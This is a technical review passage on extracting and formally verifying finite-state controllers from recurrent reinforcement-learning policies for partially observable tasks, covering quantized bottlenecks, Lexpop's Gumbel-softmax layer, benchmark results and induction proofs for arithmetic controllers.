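The value of a pair is its expected immediate reward plus the average value of the pairs that can follow. This gives one linear equation per pair, and a program called a model checker solves them. This doesn't work for a recurrent policy, whose memory can take infinitely many values, so researchers have to estimate the policy's value from simulations.

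### One bottleneck and a verification loop

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), Carr, Jansen and Topcu adapted quantized bottleneck insertion to produce finite-state controllers. They extended the work in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021). The controllers can be required to meet more specific goals than a high score, such as reaching a target with at least 90% probability without hitting an obstacle.

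They train the recurrent policy by imitation. First they compute a good policy for an agent that sees the full state, then record its runs and train an LSTM to predict its actions from the observations alone. They then insert a single QBN between the LSTM and the softmax layer that outputs the action probabilities. They don't need one for the observations, which already come from a finite set. With $B$ three-valued units, the QBN allows up to $3^B$ memory nodes, though only codes that occur in simulated runs become nodes. They also build the table of memory updates from these runs, and use the softmax layer to get the action probabilities for each node and observation.

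In Koul and colleagues' network, the previous memory code and the observation code determine the next memory code. Carr and colleagues say that in theirs, the same code, action and observation may lead to different nodes. This could happen if the LSTM keeps updating its original continuous memory, so that the code only summarizes it. They considered recording a probability for each possible next node, but judged that this would take too much extra sampling and used more nodes instead.

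The model checker then computes whether the controller meets the requirement. If it doesn't, the checker also identifies critical pairs of node and state, from which the controller is too likely to fail. Carr and colleagues use the entropy of the controller's action probabilities at these pairs to decide what to change:

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_a \mu(a) \log_{|A|} \mu(a)$$

This is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if it chooses uniformly among all $|A|$ actions. If the average is above a threshold, they conclude that the network never learned what to do in these situations, and retrain it on new runs that start there. If the average is low, they add a unit to the QBN and extract a new controller. (The outline of the 2020 paper gives this rule the other way round, but its later section and the 2021 paper agree on this version.)

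In their small example, the agent starts in one of three states that all look blue, and it must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Its entropy is 0, so the procedure adds memory. A two-node controller that alternates between up and down then meets the requirement.

The entropy test can't always distinguish the two causes of failure. If one node stands for two situations that need different actions, a controller may mix those actions, which also raises the entropy. Carr and colleagues found that, with enough training data, controllers with more nodes have lower entropy. A high value can therefore trigger retraining when the controller needs more memory.

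Verification also accounts for gaps in the recorded runs, which probably lowered the scores of the minimal machines for Acrobot and Lunar Lander. The model checker follows every combination of states that the controller and the environment can reach together, so the computed value includes whatever the controller does in situations the runs missed. The guarantee applies only to the controller and, as Carr and colleagues note, doesn't directly carry over to the recurrent network.

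### How well the verified controllers did

Carr and colleagues compared their controllers with ones whose memory updates a person had designed, and with programs that solve the POMDP from its model. In the Maze and Grid tasks, the agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It senses only the walls next to it in Maze, and only whether it has reached the goal in Grid. In Navigation, the agent has to reach a target without hitting fixed or moving obstacles, and in RockSample, a rover decides which rocks are worth drilling.

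| Task | Measure | Extracted controller | Handcrafted controller | Best solver result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(5) | steps (lower is better) | 13.29 | 14.40 | 12.04 |
| Grid(5) | steps (lower is better) | 5.91 | 6.62 | 5.42 |
| Grid(25) | steps (lower is better) | 35.32 | 531.05 | out of memory |
| Navigation(5) | success probability | 0.95 | 0.92 | out of memory |
| Navigation(20) | success probability | 0.98 | 0.96 | out of memory |
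| RockSample[5, 5] | reward (higher is better) | 15.00 | 18.40 | 19.23 |

The main advantage is that the method can handle large problems. The largest Navigation task it completed had a grid 30 cells wide. The Markov chain had about four million states, and the controller succeeded with probability 0.97. The whole procedure took 17 hours, and the next size up exceeded the limit of about 28 hours. Verification can be very fast. On Navigation(5), it took 2.2 of the 312 seconds, while training took 206.

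In the 2020 paper's results, the controllers for Maze(5) and Grid(5) take 10% and 9% more steps than the best solver's policy, although the paper describes its controllers as within 2% of the optimum.

The weak RockSample results come from the training data. The rover can check a rock before drilling, but an agent that sees the full state already knows which rocks are good and never checks, so the network had no examples of checking to imitate. Carr and colleagues had to force the agent to check the nearest rock from time to time, which they call far from optimal. A better bottleneck could not have fixed this, because the original policy had the same problem.

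In Carr and colleagues' experiments, extra memory stopped helping much at a memory size of around six to eight. Their graphs label this size as the maximum number of memory nodes, but the same symbol also stands for the number of units in the QBN, so the exact number of nodes is uncertain.

Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues applied the approach to robust POMDPs in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2025). A robust POMDP represents an infinite set of possible models, and the controller has to do well even in the worst of them. According to Hudák and colleagues, this method also discretizes the hidden states of a recurrent network. They criticize it for training the network with approximations computed from the model instead of reinforcement learning, which they say limits its scale and the quality of its policies.

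### Three objections to three-valued codes

Hudák and colleagues' own system, Lexpop, trains a recurrent policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then trains a second network to imitate it. The second network contains a different kind of bottleneck, because they have three objections to the original design:

- **The number of nodes grows exponentially.** Eight three-valued units allow 6,561 codes, and each further unit triples the number. This matters for verification because every node adds another copy of the environment's states. For a model with 520,000 states, three nodes give at most about 1.6 million pairs, while 6,561 would give 3.4 billion.
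- **The memory can't change at random.** Rounding always gives the same code for the same input, so the network can't represent random memory updates.
- **The gradients are biased.** Training through the rounding requires the straight-through estimator.

The first objection is strongest when a researcher wants an entry for every possible code. Otherwise, only the codes that occur become nodes, and Koul and colleagues' Atari networks had at most a few thousand. But Koul and colleagues couldn't choose that number in advance, and a few thousand copies of a large model are still too many for most purposes.

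Random updates can replace some memory. Suppose an agent should wait for about ten steps while its observations stay the same. A deterministic controller has to count the steps, which takes about ten nodes. A random one can use a single node and leave it with probability 0.1 at each step. It waits ten steps on average, although the actual time varies widely.

### A layer with a chosen number of nodes

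Lexpop's bottleneck has one unit for each memory node, so a researcher chooses the number of nodes directly. At each step, the network computes a score $p_i$ for every node, and a softmax turns these scores into the probability of moving to each node. The finished controller draws its next node from these probabilities.

Drawing a node is a jump, like rounding, and gradients can't pass through it. During training, Hudák and colleagues therefore use a Gumbel-softmax layer. It adds independent random numbers $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to the scores. The node with the highest sum $p_i + g_i$ is then distributed exactly as if it had been drawn from the softmax probabilities. The layer replaces this choice of the highest sum with a smooth version:

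$$y = \text{softmax}\big((p + g)/\tau\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $y$ is to a single node. Suppose three nodes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their scores can be the logarithms −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Adding the random numbers 0.2, 1.4 and −0.3 gives −0.31, 0.20 and −2.60, so the second node is selected because its sum is largest.

| Temperature | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
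|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.000 |

At temperature 1 the memory blends all three nodes, while at 0.1 it is almost entirely the second node. Hudák and colleagues lower the temperature gradually during training.

This avoids the straight-through estimator, but the gradient is correct for a network that blends nodes in its memory, not for the controller, which is always in exactly one node. The network could store information in the proportions of the blend, and that information would be lost when the blend is reduced to a single node. Lowering the temperature reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

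The second network learns from about a million recorded steps, each with an observation and the action the original policy took, but without the policy's hidden state. It is trained to match a single action per step, which Koul and colleagues found unstable. However, they used the original policy's single choice of action, while Lexpop records actions sampled from the policy's probabilities. Over many similar steps, the frequency of each recorded action therefore roughly matches its probability under the policy.

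The recorded policy differs slightly from the trained one. When the policy picks an action that is illegal in the current state, the simulator normally replaces it with a random legal one. For the recordings, Hudák and colleagues instead removed illegal actions before sampling. They report that this slightly affected performance but made extraction more stable.

### Reading off the controller

Once training is complete, Hudák and colleagues build the controller without running it in the environment. For every node $n$ and every observation $z$, they

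1. set the memory to node $n$ alone, with a 1 for that node and 0 for the others,
2. feed in $z$ and run the network for one step,
3. record its action probabilities as $\alpha(a \mid n, z)$,
4. record its probabilities for the next node as $\eta(n' \mid n, z)$.

They then discard nodes the controller can never reach from its starting point. Unlike a transition table built from runs, this table has no gaps. Some entries may describe combinations that never occurred in training, where the network has to extrapolate. But the model checker includes the effects of these entries when it computes the controller's value.

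A controller with few nodes can still be hard to read. One benchmark, network-5-10-8, has about 3,700 observations, so its three-node controller has about 11,000 node-observation pairs. Each pair has a list of action probabilities and a list of memory probabilities. Koul and colleagues wanted people to understand the machine, so they reduced the number of observation symbols as well as states. Lexpop is mainly for verification, for which only the size of the Markov chain matters.

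### What the three-node controllers scored

Hudák and colleagues tested Lexpop on seven large POMDPs. They also extracted controllers with Alergia, an older algorithm that merges recorded histories into one node when the actions that follow are statistically similar. The table compares both with SAYNT, a leading planner that searches for controllers using the model itself. Higher values are better throughout. The neural policy's values are estimated by simulation, while the others are computed from the model.

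| Benchmark | Environment states | Neural policy | Alergia | Three-node controller | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
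| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

On network-5-10-8, the three-node controller lost only about 1% of the neural policy's value, and SAYNT's cost was 27% higher than the controller's. Lexpop beat SAYNT on each of the five largest models. SAYNT did much better on rocks-16, but most of the shortfall there was already in the neural policy.

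Hudák and colleagues allowed at most three nodes, and the controllers used all three, so the results don't show that these tasks need that many. Alergia, which had no such limit, produced 4 to 20 nodes but didn't score noticeably higher on any benchmark.

The results also don't show that the Gumbel-softmax layer works better than a QBN. Hudák and colleagues couldn't get Carr and colleagues' method to run, and they don't report a version of Lexpop with three-valued codes. Their objections to such codes are reasonable, but these experiments don't test how much each one matters.

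### When the controller runs out of memory

Hudák and colleagues also looked for a single controller that works across a family of POMDPs with different transition probabilities and rewards. They score a controller by its value on the POMDP where it does worst. Lexpop trains the recurrent policy, extracts a controller, uses a verification tool to find that worst-case POMDP, adds it to the training set, and repeats.

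One of these benchmarks, avoid-large, has 7,056 possible models. On it, Lexpop's controllers had an average worst-case value of −170.5, compared with −228.4 for RFPG, the best existing method. But as the recurrent policy improved during training, the gap between its performance and that of its extracted controllers grew.

The second network probably performed worse than the original policy either because it was bad at imitating it or because its few memory nodes could not hold enough information. To find out which, Hudák and colleagues removed the bottleneck and let the second network keep a continuous memory. It then performed about as well as the original policy on the same training models. They conclude that the gap comes from the memory limit, not the training process.

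The test rules out a general failure to imitate. But removing the bottleneck lifts the limit of ten nodes and removes the random noise and blended memory of the Gumbel-softmax layer. Ten nodes may be too few, or the network may have trouble learning to use them. Repeating the experiment with 20 or 50 nodes would help separate these explanations. If the gap closed steadily as the number of nodes rose, the size of the memory would be the problem.

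### What a surrogate can't show

Using a second network as a surrogate for the original policy requires only observations and actions, so the method works for any kind of policy. The surrogate can also have whatever structure makes verification easy.

However, the memory nodes in Lexpop's surrogate needn't correspond to anything in the original network, because a different network learned them in order to predict the same actions. In Koul and colleagues' method, the QBN encodes the original policy's hidden state, so a researcher can collect the memory vectors that share a code and examine what they have in common, although fine-tuning may have changed the network somewhat.

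Hudák and colleagues also designed the surrogate to rely on memory as little as possible. They made it larger than the original policy network so that it could compute more from the current observation, and they randomly switched off parts of its recurrent layer during training so that it would not overuse memory. These choices are sensible for finding small controllers, but they make the surrogate's memory use a poor estimate of the original's.

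A recorded game of Pong can fit both a reactive and an open-loop description. Lexpop's design would favor the reactive one, even if the original policy was open-loop.

A researcher could partly restore the connection between the two networks by running both on the same observations and testing whether the original's hidden state predicts the surrogate's current node. As with the Sokoban probes, the researcher would also need to edit the original's memory to show that the original uses this information.

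### Controllers proved correct for inputs of any length

A model checker can compute how well a controller performs, but it doesn't show that the controller follows a particular procedure. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) prove that their controllers for arithmetic do follow one. They train a network on recorded runs of a known algorithm, such as schoolbook addition.

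The network moves around an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves. The recordings contain what the original algorithm read, wrote and did, but not its internal state, so the network has to develop its own memory. For symbol $x_t$, this memory changes according to

$$h_t = A[x_t]\, h_{t-1}$$

with a separate learned matrix $A[x]$ for each symbol. Similar matrices determine what to write and where to move. In one version, each column of each matrix is a probability distribution, so the memory is a set of probabilities over discrete states, much like the blended memory in Lexpop's bottleneck.

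Papazov and colleagues extract finite-state machines in two ways. One method runs the network, groups memory vectors that lie close together, and merges the groups into states. If the result is inconsistent, it starts again with a smaller distance. Transitions that never occurred remain undefined, as in Koul and colleagues' tables. The other method, for the version with probabilities, continues training with a penalty on each distribution:

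$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The penalty is 0.5 when two outcomes are equally likely, 0.18 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one outcome is certain. As the penalty's weight increases, each column puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. Taking the largest entry in every column then gives a complete machine without any sampled runs.

The trained networks generalize to much longer inputs than those in their training data. Papazov and colleagues trained one on 25 recordings of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits, and it passed all their tests with 5,000-digit numbers. The longest of these additions takes about 50 million steps, and every step was correct.

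Even so, passing tests doesn't prove that a controller is correct. They construct a faulty 14-state controller that matches the correct 11-state addition algorithm on every input within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. They also prove that no general procedure can compute, for any two such controllers, an input length up to which testing would be enough.

They therefore prove equivalence by induction. Each proof matches states of the extracted machine with stages of the known algorithm and shows that every possible step produces the same action and preserves the match, so the machine and the algorithm agree for any number of steps. The eight proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication and a program that can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, generated the proofs, and Papazov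 and colleagues checked them. A program also checks the finite lists of transitions, but the induction arguments rely on human review.

This kind of proof requires a known algorithm to compare with. Koul and colleagues had one for the Tomita grammars, but nobody has written down the procedure the agent is supposed to have learned for Pong or Breakout.

The proofs also apply to the extracted machines, and extending them to the neural networks requires further assumptions. For machines built from sampled runs, we must assume that no future run would change the graph. In one example, the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but can't prove it for every input.

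In the version with probabilities, the memory must stay close to a single state throughout every run. In Papazov and colleagues' example, the probability of the second most likely outcome fell to about $10^{-7}$. If a state lost that fraction of its probability at every step and never regained any, it would have only 37% left after ten million steps, and the longest addition takes more steps than that. Longer training with a stronger penalty made these probabilities far smaller, but not zero.
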